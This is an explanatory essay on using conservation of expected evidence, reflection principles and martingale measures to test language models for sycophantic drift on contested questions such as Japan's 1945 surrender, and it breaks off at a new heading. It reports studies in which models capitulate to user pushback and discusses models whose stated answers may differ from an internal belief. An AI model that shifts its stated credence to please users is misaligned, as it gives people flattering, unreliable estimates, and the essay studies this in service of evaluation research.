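# Conservation of expected evidence as a test for sycophantic drift in language models

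## What the rule says and why it needs no answer key

Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability about changes of mind. A person who reasons coherently cannot expect, on average, to become more or less confident of a claim than they are now, because if they could foresee the change, they should already have made it. The rule has a long history in statistics and philosophy, and it may have a new use in testing language models, the systems behind chat assistants. These models often shift their answers toward whatever the user has just said, and researchers call this sycophancy when the shift goes further than it should. The usual way to detect it requires questions with known answers. The rule might work without them because it compares a model's probabilities with one another rather than with the truth.

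Historians still argue over whether Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 if the United States had not dropped the atomic bombs. Suppose a user asks a model for the probability, and the model answers 60%. The user objects that this is far too high because the army would never have let the cabinet give in. The model thanks the user for an important point and lowers its answer to 40%. In a separate conversation, another user asks the same question, gets the same 60%, and objects that it is far too low because the country was already beaten. The model thanks this user too and raises its answer to 80%. Both users' points appear in school textbooks. Something seems to have gone wrong, but it is hard to say what, because nobody can rerun 1945 to check either answer, and each reply on its own reads like ordinary open-mindedness.

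### Credences and the evidence that moves them

A credence is the probability that someone gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The credence before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next.

How far a credence should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A credence of 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 turns those odds into 3 to 1, or 75%. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the credence.

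Now let H be a claim and E an observation that may or may not come. P(H | E) stands for the probability of H given E. Conservation of expected evidence is then the equation

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

On the left is the prior. On the right is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how probable the reasoner thinks it is. The proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

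P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

The first line is the law of total probability, which holds because whenever H is true, E is either true or false. The second line rewrites each term using the definition of conditional probability, so P(H and E) becomes P(E) × P(H | E).

In an invented example, a historian is 60% confident that Japan would have surrendered without the bombs, and she is about to read a minister's diary from that summer. She thinks the diary has a 95% chance of recording talk of peace terms if the claim is true, and a 70% chance if it is false, since ministers discuss many options. She therefore expects to find such talk with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.85. Finding it would raise her credence to 0.57 / 0.85, or about 67%, while finding none would lower it to 0.03 / 0.15, or 20%. She has an 85% chance of gaining about 7 points and a 15% chance of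 losing 40. Each product is 6 points, so the expected change is zero. She can be this confident that the diary will support her view only because the support would be weak.

The rule takes its name from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay that opens with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that the courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. They likewise took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Yudkowsky points out that Spee could see the fault because he met many of the accused. Anyone who followed a single case would have heard only one of the two opposite arguments, which can sound reasonable on its own.

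A single conversation with a model also shows only one branch, which is why the opening example needed two users. Even two branches are not enough to show that the model is incoherent, because coherence depends on the probability the model assigns to each objection as well as on how far its estimate moves. Suppose that one objection or the other is certain to come. If the model assigns them equal probability, the revised estimates of 40% and 80% average to 60%, which matches the starting estimate. But if it assigns 90% probability to the objection that its figure is too high, the average is 44%, so a starting estimate of 60% is incoherent. (A full treatment also has to include the users who raise no objection.)

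### Where the rule comes from

The equation is standard probability theory. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The step from the equation to a rule about opinions over time took more argument.

But the two-line proof uses only probabilities that the reasoner holds today, so it doesn't guarantee that the historian will move to 67% once she has read the diary. A conditional probability is the fair price today for a bet that lapses if the condition fails. In *Temporal coherence*, a set of lecture slides, the statistician Michael Goldstein sees "no obvious relationship" between that price and the opinion a person will later hold.

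Goldstein derives the rule from a modest assumption: if you are certain that you will not prefer gamble A to gamble B tomorrow, you should not strictly prefer A today. Suppose also that the penalty for an estimate is its squared error. The assumption then implies that you must expect tomorrow's estimate to do at least as well as any other quantity whose value you will know by tomorrow. Now imagine that you expect tomorrow's estimate to be 5 points too high on average. "Tomorrow's estimate minus 5" is also a quantity you will know tomorrow, and you would expect it to have a smaller error, which contradicts the assumption. The expected bias must therefore be zero, so today's credence equals the average of the credences you might hold tomorrow. Goldstein does not claim that rationality demands the assumption, only that it will often seem reasonable.

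He had published on the subject much earlier, in "The Prevision of a Prevision" (1983), where "prevision" is the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti's word for an expectation. A year later the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in "Belief and the Will" (1984), put forward what he called the reflection principle. In symbols, with P₀ for today's credences and P₁ for tomorrow's,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Your credence in A today, conditional on your giving A a credence of r tomorrow, should be r. It follows that today's credence in A should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, each weighted by today's probability that you will have it, which is conservation of expected evidence again. Spohn (2023) calls this averaged form the iteration principle and credits it to his own work of 1978 and to Goldstein's paper. He describes a present opinion as a "weighted mixture" of the later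 opinions a person might reach by changes they would regard as improvements.

That last condition matters because people can also foresee forgetting things or taking a drug, and Maher (1992) denies that rationality requires reflection. The term "reflection" is also used somewhat loosely. Van Fraassen's version concerns a supposition about tomorrow's credence, while Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle roughly as a match between current credence and expected future credence. The averaged version is the one a test on a language model can use, since a model's later answers are rarely certain in advance.

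### The same rule over many steps

Most conversations have more than one exchange, so let p₀ be the credence at the start and pₙ the credence after the nth exchange. If the rule holds at every step, the expected value of the next credence, given everything known so far, is the current credence. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. So at the start of the conversation, the expected value of pₙ is p₀ for every n.

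A martingale can move a lot. If the truth about a claim eventually comes out, a coherent reasoner who starts at 60% expects to end at 100% with probability 0.6 and at 0% with probability 0.4, which averages to 60%. The reasoner may even predict the direction of the next move, as the historian could with her diary, but the likely move must then be smaller than the unlikely one, so that the expected change is still zero. A single long slide toward a user's opinion therefore proves little, just as a gambler in a fair game will sometimes lose ten times in a row. To show a violation, a researcher needs either many conversations in which the rises and falls predictably don't cancel out, or the model's own forecast that they won't cancel out.

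Pruss (2015), in the blog post *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, treats van Fraassen's principle as a special case of the martingale property for anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem and is sure to stay rational. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, gets the martingale property without assuming any particular model of how beliefs change. He starts from coherence over time, applied to a person's degrees of belief about their own degrees of belief. This helps with language models because a researcher need not assume that they use anything like Bayes' theorem internally. Skyrms's argument still requires expectations about one's own later credences, and researchers would need to test whether a model has usable ones.

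### Sycophancy on questions without an answer

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines sycophancy as an excessive tendency to go along with what a user seems to want or believe, even at the cost of sound judgment. The word "excessive" matters because a user's disagreement (pushback, for short) is sometimes informed, and a sensible listener then adjusts their view. Capitulation is a shift toward the user's view that is larger than the information in the objection warrants, and sycophantic drift is capitulation that builds up over several turns. Both definitions assume there is some way to tell how large a shift an objection warrants.

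On factual questions, researchers avoid this problem by using an answer key. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style problems. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly when nobody offered an opinion. They then added a claim in favour of the wrong option that another model found most plausible, and counted how often the model under test switched to it. They needed the key to select the questions, identify the wrong options, and count a switch as an error. None of these steps is possible for the question about Japan in 1945. A researcher could substitute the majority view of historians, but then the score would measure agreement with that majority, and a model that rightly learned something from a dissenting user would score lower.

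Even where an answer key exists, checking against it measures something slightly different from capitulation. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Good evidence can point to a false answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. Their results also show that a low rate of switching can be a misleading measure of success. In a comparison that included questions the models had first got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, including cases where it was correct, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery may therefore have been a general tendency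 to keep its first answer.

Without an answer key, the simplest option is to count how often a model changes its answer after pushback, but that count cannot distinguish capitulation from a reasonable response to what the user said. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes Bayesian measures of sycophancy, notes that existing methods either describe changes in behaviour or judge them against an objective truth, which limits their use on subjective or uncertain tasks.

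A consistency check is attractive here because the model supplies every number. A researcher can ask for a credence, ask how likely the user is to object, and record the credence with and without the objection. If the average of those last two credences, weighted by the stated chance of an objection, is far from the starting credence, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The researcher can establish this without deciding whether Japan would have surrendered. Coherence is a weak requirement, though, because a model could give a 95% credence to an absurd claim and still pass, as long as it did not predict that its credence would change.

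### What a model's "belief" is

Here, a language model's "belief" means only the probability it expresses. Researchers can measure this by asking the model for a number, asking a yes-or-no question many times and taking the share of yeses, or reading off the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. These methods can give different results, so a sound test uses the same one throughout.

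*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) makes the further assumption that training leaves a truthful belief in the model. It defines a sycophancy rate from 0, where the model always reports that belief, to 1, where it always follows the user. As evidence, the paper cites cases where a model's written reasoning argues for one conclusion and its final answer is the opposite. These cases show that a model's outputs can conflict. Calling one output the belief and the other a concession to the user is an interpretation that these cases don't establish, and the equation does not depend on it.

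Shapira and colleagues looked for a gap of this kind on their factual questions. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, which is some evidence against a separate private opinion. Those questions had an answer key, however, and the matter is less settled for contested questions. Either way, the person who asked about 1945 receives the expressed figure, and if that figure can be expected to rise or fall on average, it was a poor estimate to begin with.

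## When giving way to pushback breaks the rule, and when it does not

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a conversation once the observation in question is the user's objection. Before the user replies, the model assigns some probability, q, to pushback. Then either the user objects, or the user does something else, such as agreeing, asking a follow-up question or leaving. With these two branches, the rule becomes

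q × (credence after pushback) + (1 − q) × (credence without pushback) = present credence

Any three of the four numbers in this branch equation determine the fourth, so a researcher who knows the starting credence, q and the credence after pushback can calculate what the credence must be if there is no pushback.

If an objection would lower a model's credence in an answer, the lack of one has to raise it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* makes the general point, treating "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" as a special case of the rule. So a model that lowers its credence when a user objects should also raise it when the user thanks it and leaves, though it would be odd for the model to announce the increase.

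### How far an expected objection can move a credence

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives 70% to the claim that Japan would have surrendered in 1945 without the atomic bombs. It assigns a probability of 60% to pushback, and pushback brings its credence down to 50%. The credence without pushback must then be

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0

So the model has to become certain of a contested historical claim when a user doesn't object to it. This is only just coherent, because the model would have to assume that every user would object if the claim were false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an objection is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 100%, if the claim is false, and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 43%, if it is true.

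If the probability of pushback is raised to 75% and the other numbers stay the same, the credence without pushback becomes (0.7 − 0.75 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.3. A credence can't exceed 1, so 0.7, 0.75 and 0.5 can't all belong to one coherent set of opinions, whatever the truth about 1945 is.

The same algebra shows that pushback can coherently lower a credence of c by an average of at most (1 − c) × (1 − q) / q. For a model that starts at 70%, the limit is as follows.

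| Probability the model assigns to pushback | Largest coherent fall | Lowest credence after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 points | 40% |
| 60% | 20 points | 50% |
| 75% | 10 points | 60% |
| 90% | 3.3 points | 66.7% |
| 100% | none | 70% |

The more confidently a model expects an objection, the less that objection can move it under the rule. When the model considers an objection very unlikely, this limit disappears. If it assigns only 5% to pushback, its confidence could fall from 70% to zero when pushback came, because a rise to about 74% when none came would keep the average at 70%. Some theories of belief allow even more freedom after a surprise. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a proposal by Ortoleva (2012) in which a person applies Bayes' rule after events they anticipated but reconsiders their prior after a sufficiently unlikely one.

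The credence after pushback has to be an average over the objections the model might hear. A model that expects pushback with 75% probability can still drop to 50% credence after an unusually good objection, as long as it would drop less, or rise, after the others, so one large concession doesn't show that the model broke the rule.

A more ordinary failure involves no impossible numbers. Suppose the model falls from 70% to 50% after pushback and stays at 70% otherwise. With q at 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58, which is 12 points below the starting credence. A model that lowers its credence after an objection and leaves it unchanged otherwise will break the rule for any q above zero, by q times the fall. To find this gap, a researcher also has to measure the model's credence without pushback, whereas the impossible case needs only three numbers.

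### A user who always objects

Some users disagree with any answer. If the model's answer is 70%, they call it too high, and if it had been 30%, they would have called it too low. When the model can predict this with certainty, q is 100% and the second branch has probability zero, so the average credence after pushback must equal the present credence.

The objection was certain to come whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The user's supporting argument can still be informative, because the model doesn't know in advance how good it will be.

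Suppose the model starts with 70% credence in a claim and sorts arguments against it into strong and weak. It assigns a 60% chance to hearing a strong argument if the claim is false and a 30% chance if it is true, since false claims usually have more wrong with them. The total probability of a strong argument is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. A strong argument should lower the credence to 0.21 / 0.39, or about 54%. A weak one should raise it to 0.49 / 0.61, or about 80%, because a determined opponent has searched for a good objection and not found one. Weighted by 39% and 61%, the two results average to the original 70%.

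If a user habitually objects, a coherent model would sometimes report more confidence after an objection. A model whose confidence falls after every objection, whether the argument is strong or weak, violates the rule. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2023) states a similar requirement, that no way of updating that Bayes' rule could produce can move beliefs toward the same conclusion after every possible signal.

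All this depends on the model having information about what sort of user it is answering. An experimenter can script a user to disagree with every answer, but the model doesn't have that information unless the prompt includes it. Without it, the model could reasonably treat the objection as a sign that its answer was unusual.

### Opposite drifts that cancel

The main weakness of the branch equation is that opposite shifts can cancel, as they could for the two users who disputed the 60% estimate for 1945. For example, a model might assign 50% to a contested claim and equal probabilities to the user supporting or opposing it. If its estimate rises to 70% with a supporter and falls to 30% with an opponent, the average is still 50%. The model satisfies the rule even though its estimate always ends up favoring the user's view.

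Giving way to pushback is also consistent with Bayes' theorem if the model's posteriors average to its prior. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that some signal could have produced any such set of posteriors. The only question is whether the user's arguments are plausibly strong enough evidence to be that signal.

When a user argues for the claim, the model's odds rise from 1:1 to 7:3, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3. Because the model expects equal numbers of users on each side, this means that 70% of users would argue for the claim if it were true and 30% if it were false. A user picked at random would therefore be right 70% of the time.

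For some questions this is realistic. A nurse who disputes a model's guess about how her own ward handles night shifts is surely right more often than that, and the model should move further. On a contested question it is much harder to believe. Most people who argue about Japan's surrender are drawing on the same books and the same school lessons, and informed people disagree even after reading all of them. If each user's side really were independent evidence with a ratio of 2.3, five users in a row who took the same side would multiply the odds by 69 and bring the credence from 50% to almost 99%. An opinion poll of moderate size would settle the matter, and historians could stop looking in archives. (The users' opinions are not independent, of course, but then the later ones ought to count for less, and a model that meets each user in a fresh conversation has no way to discount them.)

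A researcher can test whether a shift in credence is coherent by asking the model how likely a user would be to argue for the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. If the model gives the same answer to both, the user's side has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the model's credence must stay at 50%. Shifting to 70% after learning only the user's side would then contradict the model's own answers, and an opposite shift with another user wouldn't remove the contradiction. If the model instead answers 70% and 30%, the shift is coherent. The researcher may find those answers absurd, but the equation can't be used to show that, because it depends on how users behave.

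It also helps to record the model's credence after the user announces a side but before they argue for it. Suppose the user begins, "I think Japan would have surrendered anyway, and I'll explain why." The announcement is now in the model's context, so possible drift toward the other side can no longer cancel drift toward the user's side. If the credence is 50% after the announcement, it must still average 50% after the arguments. If strong arguments come 60% of the time and raise it to 70%, weak ones must lower it to 20%. If the model can be expected to finish at 70% whatever the user argues, its credence moves a foreseeable 20 points, which breaks the rule.

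The model could avoid this by jumping to 70% on hearing the announcement. It would satisfy the rule at the second step, but only by treating a bare statement of opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The likelihood questions apply to that claim. Splitting the message in two therefore separates the effect of knowing the user's side from the effect of the user's reasons, which a single measurement at the end of the conversation would mix.

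### Repeating an objection and having the last word

In another invented conversation, a model's confidence in a claim falls from 80% to 65% when the user objects, then to 50% and 35% as the user repeats the objection twice in the same words. The model has treated the three statements as evidence against the claim, with likelihood ratios of about 2.2, 1.9 and 1.9. That might be justified if three independent people had objected, but it usually isn't when one person repeats the same objection.

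However, calling the slide incoherent requires two assumptions. One is that the second and third statements add no information, meaning that the user would be as likely to repeat the objection if the claim were true as if it were false. This can fail when the model has replied with a good counterargument, because a user who considers it and still disagrees may know something relevant. Persistence is then weak evidence against the claim. But in that case the model's credence must rise if the user gives up, and each further repetition should normally count for less than the one before. The other assumption is that the model processed the objection properly the first time, since a model that misunderstood it has a reason to update when the user repeats it.

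Conservation of expected evidence adds a check that does not require judging how much weight persistence deserves. After the first objection, the model is at 65%. By the formula above, a fall to 50% when the user repeats the objection is coherent only if the model thought the repetition was at most 70% likely. If the user has said, "I'll keep telling you this until you get it," and the model believes it, the next two falls are foreseeable, so the model should either have made them at once or not make them at all.

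The order of the arguments raises a similar problem. Suppose one speaker argues for a claim and another against it, using fixed texts, and a model that starts at 50% always ends at 70% if the supporter speaks last and at 30% if the opponent does. Multiplying the prior odds by the two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order, so the two final credences should match. This inference requires that the order carries no information and that neither text answers the other. A researcher can meet the first condition by choosing the order with a coin toss and telling the model so. In a live debate, the second speaker has heard the first, and a successful rebuttal is stronger evidence than the same words from someone who hasn't heard the opposing argument.

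Before anyone speaks, this model satisfies the branch equation, because 70% and 30% average to 50% when a coin decides the order. It fails after the first argument. If the supporter has spoken and the model is at 70%, its information already implies that the opponent speaks next and that it will end at 30%. Its credence is therefore 40 points above the one it should expect to have after the second argument. A coherent listener who knew that the second argument would exactly offset the first would have stayed at 50% throughout. If the speakers keep alternating and the model's credence swings with them, it shows excess movement, which means that its credence moves more than the uncertainty it resolves can account for.

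### Whose expectation counts

All of these examples use the model's expectation of how often users will object. Researchers usually observe how often users do object in an experiment, which can be very different.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in a claim and expects pushback with a probability of only 30%. If its confidence falls to 50% when pushback comes and rises to about 79% when it doesn't, it satisfies the equation (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.786 = 0.7). An experimenter then runs it through a thousand conversations in which 90% of users object. Its average final confidence is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.786, or about 53%. The experimenter sees a large, regular drift toward the objectors, but the model may be coherent and only miscalibrated about how often users object. If the experimenter tells the model that nine in ten users will object, and it accepts this figure but still falls to 50%, it breaks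 the rule, because the largest coherent fall is now 3.3 points.

An observer who disagrees with a model about a claim can predict which way the model will move, even if the model is coherent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general result about two Bayesians with different priors, Anne and Bob. Under certain ordering conditions, Anne expects more informative evidence to bring Bob's estimate closer, on average, to her own prior. Suppose Bob is at 50%, Anne is at 90%, and a signal is right 70% of the time. Anne expects the signal to favour the claim with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so she expects Bob to end up at about 56% on average. If the signal is right 90% of the time, she expects him to reach about 76%. Bob himself expects no change on average in either case. A user who is convinced of a claim can therefore predict that a coherent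 model will move toward their view, and this prediction doesn't show that the model is sycophantic.

Knowing the truth has the same effect. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* compares two statistical hypotheses that start at 50% each. The probability of the first is expected to rise to 60% if it is true and fall to 40% if the second is true. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected change is zero, but someone who knows which hypothesis is true can predict the drift. Nobody has that knowledge on contested questions, but an experimenter who selects only arguments for one side is in a comparable position, because the experimenter can predict which side the evidence will favor and the model may not be able to.

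These differences matter for statistics that pool many conversations. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a measure of predictable drift in language models that needs no answer key. They fit the line

change in credence = β₁ × (prior credence) + β₀ + error

across many questions and take the slope β₁ as the score. If the average change is zero at every level of prior credence, the slope is zero. A positive slope means entrenchment, since high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. A user who always objects would produce the reverse. If a model goes from 70% to 50% with such a user, and from 30% to 50%, the slope is −1. If every user instead pushes the credence up by 10 points wherever it starts, the slope is zero and the whole drift is in β₀, so a study of capitulation would have to look at both coefficients.

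A nonzero slope means that the changes in credence were predictable from the prior credences in that sample. A researcher can conclude that the model is not Bayesian only by also assuming that its expectations about the incoming evidence were correct. He et al. present the martingale property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but the property holds relative to the reasoner's own probabilities, while a regression uses the frequencies in the data.

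### What observed credences can refute

A researcher could conclude very little from credences alone, without asking the model what it expects, according to a result by the economist Pooya Molavi. In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) considers people who update by Bayes' rule but may have false beliefs about the signals they receive. He shows that a series of beliefs is consistent with this kind of updating if the prior contains a "grain" of the average posterior, meaning that the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution.

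The condition sounds technical, but a familiar case shows how weak it is. Let a researcher record a thousand conversations, and in every one of them let the user object and the model fall from 70% to 50%. The average posterior is 50%, and

0.7 = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.0

The prior is therefore a mixture of the observed posterior and a second credence of 100%, so the grain condition holds. The model might have assigned a 60% chance to pushback, as in the first worked example, and a 40% chance to some message that would have made it certain, though this message never came in a thousand tries. The researcher sees only the branch with pushback and can always imagine another branch that would make the condition hold.

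For a yes-or-no question, a model fails this test only if its credence starts at exactly 0 or 100% and then moves, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero. From any other starting credence, any later credences are consistent with Bayesian updating under some false picture of the evidence. Molavi concludes that this result casts doubt on whether researchers can test Bayesian updating in many environments. If he is right, transcripts that show a model repeatedly giving way may be good evidence of a bad habit, but they don't by themselves show that the model is incoherent.

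An experiment can do better by limiting what the subject may suppose. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that laboratory data always test the theory of updating jointly with the subjects' guesses about how the experiment works. With no restrictions on those guesses, they find that "anything goes". But when the possible signals are known, *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) states that a Bayesian account exists if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with every weight above zero.

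A prompt can tell a language model that the user will send one of two prepared messages. If the model's confidence starts at 70% and would fall to 50% after the first message and 60% after the second, the model is incoherent, provided that it believes the prompt. Whatever probabilities it assigns to the messages, the weighted average of 50% and 60% can't be 70%. If its confidence would instead move to 50% and 75%, the average is 70% when the messages have probabilities of 20% and 80%, so the model passes unless its own forecast of the messages is different.

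Bohren and Hauser consider how a person updates together with the person's forecast, which is the distribution of later beliefs they anticipate. They prove that a single Bayesian account of the evidence, true or false, can explain both when two conditions hold. The forecast must average to the prior, and the beliefs that can actually result must be the same ones that the forecast allows for. The first condition extends the branch equation to any number of branches. A language model violates the second if it forecasts that its belief can only end at 65% or 75% and the belief then ends at 40%.

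A model that gives way to pushback can still pass the test if it misjudges its own behaviour. Bohren and Hauser describe a naive person who expects to interpret future evidence correctly but then interprets it with a bias. A hypothetical model of this type starts at 70% and forecasts a 5% chance of falling to 50% and a 95% chance of rising to about 71%, which average to 70% as the rule requires. In practice, it falls to 50% in 80% of its conversations. The formal conditions still hold because it forecast both outcomes as possible, although its forecast of its own behaviour is badly wrong. A researcher could show the model its record and ask for a new forecast. If the model then forecasts that it will end at about 54% on average but still reports 70%, the two numbers are inconsistent.

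### When drift toward the objector is incoherent

The strongest design would therefore control what the model knows about the user and ask for its credence before and after the user argues. For example, suppose a model gives a claim 70% credence. A researcher tells it that the next user disagrees with every answer and will call this figure too high, using an argument drawn at random from a pool described in the prompt. The researcher records the model's credence after this warning, then runs many copies of the conversation, each with a different argument from the pool. Suppose the credence is still 70% after the warning but averages 55% after the arguments. If the model had a record of this shift when it repeated the 70%, the 15-point drift is incoherent, because the model could have foreseen it and had not adjusted for it.

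Each part of the design rules out an innocent explanation for the shift in the model's answers. The warning makes q equal to 100% in the model's own estimate, so cases in which users don't object or push the other way can't offset the shift. The arguments have to be drawn at random because arguments chosen for their strength would move even a coherent listener who expected ordinary ones. The record rules out the explanation that the model merely doesn't know its own habits. The researcher also has to repeat the measurements without any objection, because the answers may vary by several points between runs, and a difference of that size would not be evidence of drift.

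If the model instead drops to 55% after the warning and stays there on average, it satisfies the branch equation. It has still conceded 15 points to a user who would have objected to anything, and the likelihood questions can show that this concession contradicts its other answers. A model that never changes its credence passes every version of the test, so passing doesn't prove good judgment, even though the test can detect capitulation.

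Experimental controls cannot guarantee that a model should treat its later credence as better than its present one. If the model predicts that flattery or a confusing conversation will distort its answer, it has no reason to adopt the distorted credence in advance.

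## Reasons a rational person might foresee a change of mind

A model that predicts that flattery will distort its later answer is in the kind of position philosophers have argued about since van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. They have described many cases in which a person foresees a change in their own credence and is right not to adopt the new credence in advance. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find the principle implausible because of such cases. If one of these cases applies to a language model under pushback, the model might drift predictably toward its users' views without reasoning badly.

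### Drugs, forgetting and persuasion

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it can predict their later credence exactly, and the reflection principle would require them to be 99% confident already. William Talbott's example, from the same year, involves ordinary forgetting. A person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget this dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their credence that they had spaghetti on this night will later be 10%, but it shouldn't be 10% while they are eating.

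Briggs discusses both cases, along with one from Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) that is closer to a chat assistant's situation. You are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Even if he is guessing, he will be right half the time, so a report of heads should raise your credence in heads to 95%, but you can foresee that it will rise to 100%.

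Van Fraassen defended his principle with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that a person considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a model that could bet assigns a claim a probability of 70%. It also assigns an even chance to a user talking it down to 50%, and its estimate of the claim's probability if that happened is still 70%. A bookmaker offers it three bets.

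1. The model pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. If the model's credence doesn't fall to 50%, the bookmaker cancels the sale and returns the money.
2. The model stakes 10 cents, at even odds, on its credence falling to 50%.
3. If its credence does fall, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, which the model now considers a fair price.

If the model's credence falls, it loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 on the side bet. If its credence doesn't fall, it loses only the 10 cents on the side bet. Either way, it ends up 10 cents poorer, whether or not the claim is true.

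This argument works equally well against the person with the pill. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from them that pays out if the person can fly, for a cent before the dose, and sell it back for 99 cents afterwards, but nobody would conclude that the person should start believing they can fly. Briggs argues that a Dutch book can expose two different problems. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain has contradictory credences, and will lose money in any weather if they buy both tickets at those prices. The present opinions of the person with the pill don't contradict each other. The person only suspects that they will reason badly later, which Briggs calls self-doubt, and that suspicion may be accurate.

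To distinguish self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs holds a person's bets fixed and asks whether those bets would lose in every possible world, including worlds where the person's opinions develop differently. Suppose the model's credence never falls, so it makes only the first two bets. Those bets would have won 40 cents in a world where its credence had fallen and the claim was true. Since the bets don't lose in every world, the model is self-doubting rather than incoherent by this test.

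*Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects the idea that a person's credences at different times must fit together. He holds that one person's earlier and later selves are not related in an importantly different way from two people, so rationality requires neither reflection nor updating by Bayes' theorem. A researcher who agreed with Hedden could still ask a model, all at once, for its credence, its probability of pushback, and its credence conditional on pushback. The law of total probability still applies to these answers because they are all present opinions.

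### Is a model under pushback like the drugged person?

Briggs replaces the reflection principle with a corrected version:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to be too high, given the evidence they will then have. For Persi's report of heads, r is 100% and D is 5 points. When a person is certain that they will update properly on true evidence, D is zero and the original principle returns. Averaging over all the values that r might take gives

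present credence = expected later credence − expected distortion

The gap in the branch equation therefore measures how much distortion a model must predict in its own later estimate for its numbers to be consistent. For example, a model might give a claim 70% and forecast that it will end at 55% on average. Those numbers are consistent if it also predicts that pushback will leave its estimate 15 points too low.

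Distortions can cancel, however. If Persi is equally persuasive about tails, you will end at 100% or 0% when you should end at 95% or 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, so a test based on averages would not detect that you always believe Persi too much.

A model that has read its own record and predicts that the next user will persuade it to lower its answer from 70% resembles the person holding the pill. It has good reason to keep answering 70% for now, because the coming change won't depend on anything that happened in 1945. But this excuses only predicting the shift. Although Maher denies that rationality requires reflection, he argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to actually make a shift that violates reflection. The later answer, which is the one the user takes away, is therefore still at fault.

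The model also has an advantage over the drugged person, because the information that let it predict it would give way could also help it resist. Its first answer, its reasons and any warning about its habits are all still in the conversation when the objection arrives. Training may have made giving way as involuntary as the effect of a drug, leaving the model unable to use that information. That would explain the drift, but it would also be the defect that a test for sycophancy is supposed to find.

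Forgetting is a better reason to foresee a change of mind. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and some systems drop or summarise the earliest messages of a very long conversation. If the evidence for the first answer is lost but the user's objections remain, moving toward the user's view may be the right response to the remaining text. A researcher can rule this out by keeping conversations short or by repeating the original evidence before the final question.

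Another of Briggs's cases limits how far these excuses apply. A scientist in a small town believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs argues that she should be less confident already, before any contrary evidence arrives, because she expects to have good reasons for doubt and nothing is wrong with her future judgment. Likewise, if a model considers its users' objections generally sound, open-mindedness doesn't justify giving a confident first answer that it plans to retreat from.

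### Arguments that contain no new facts

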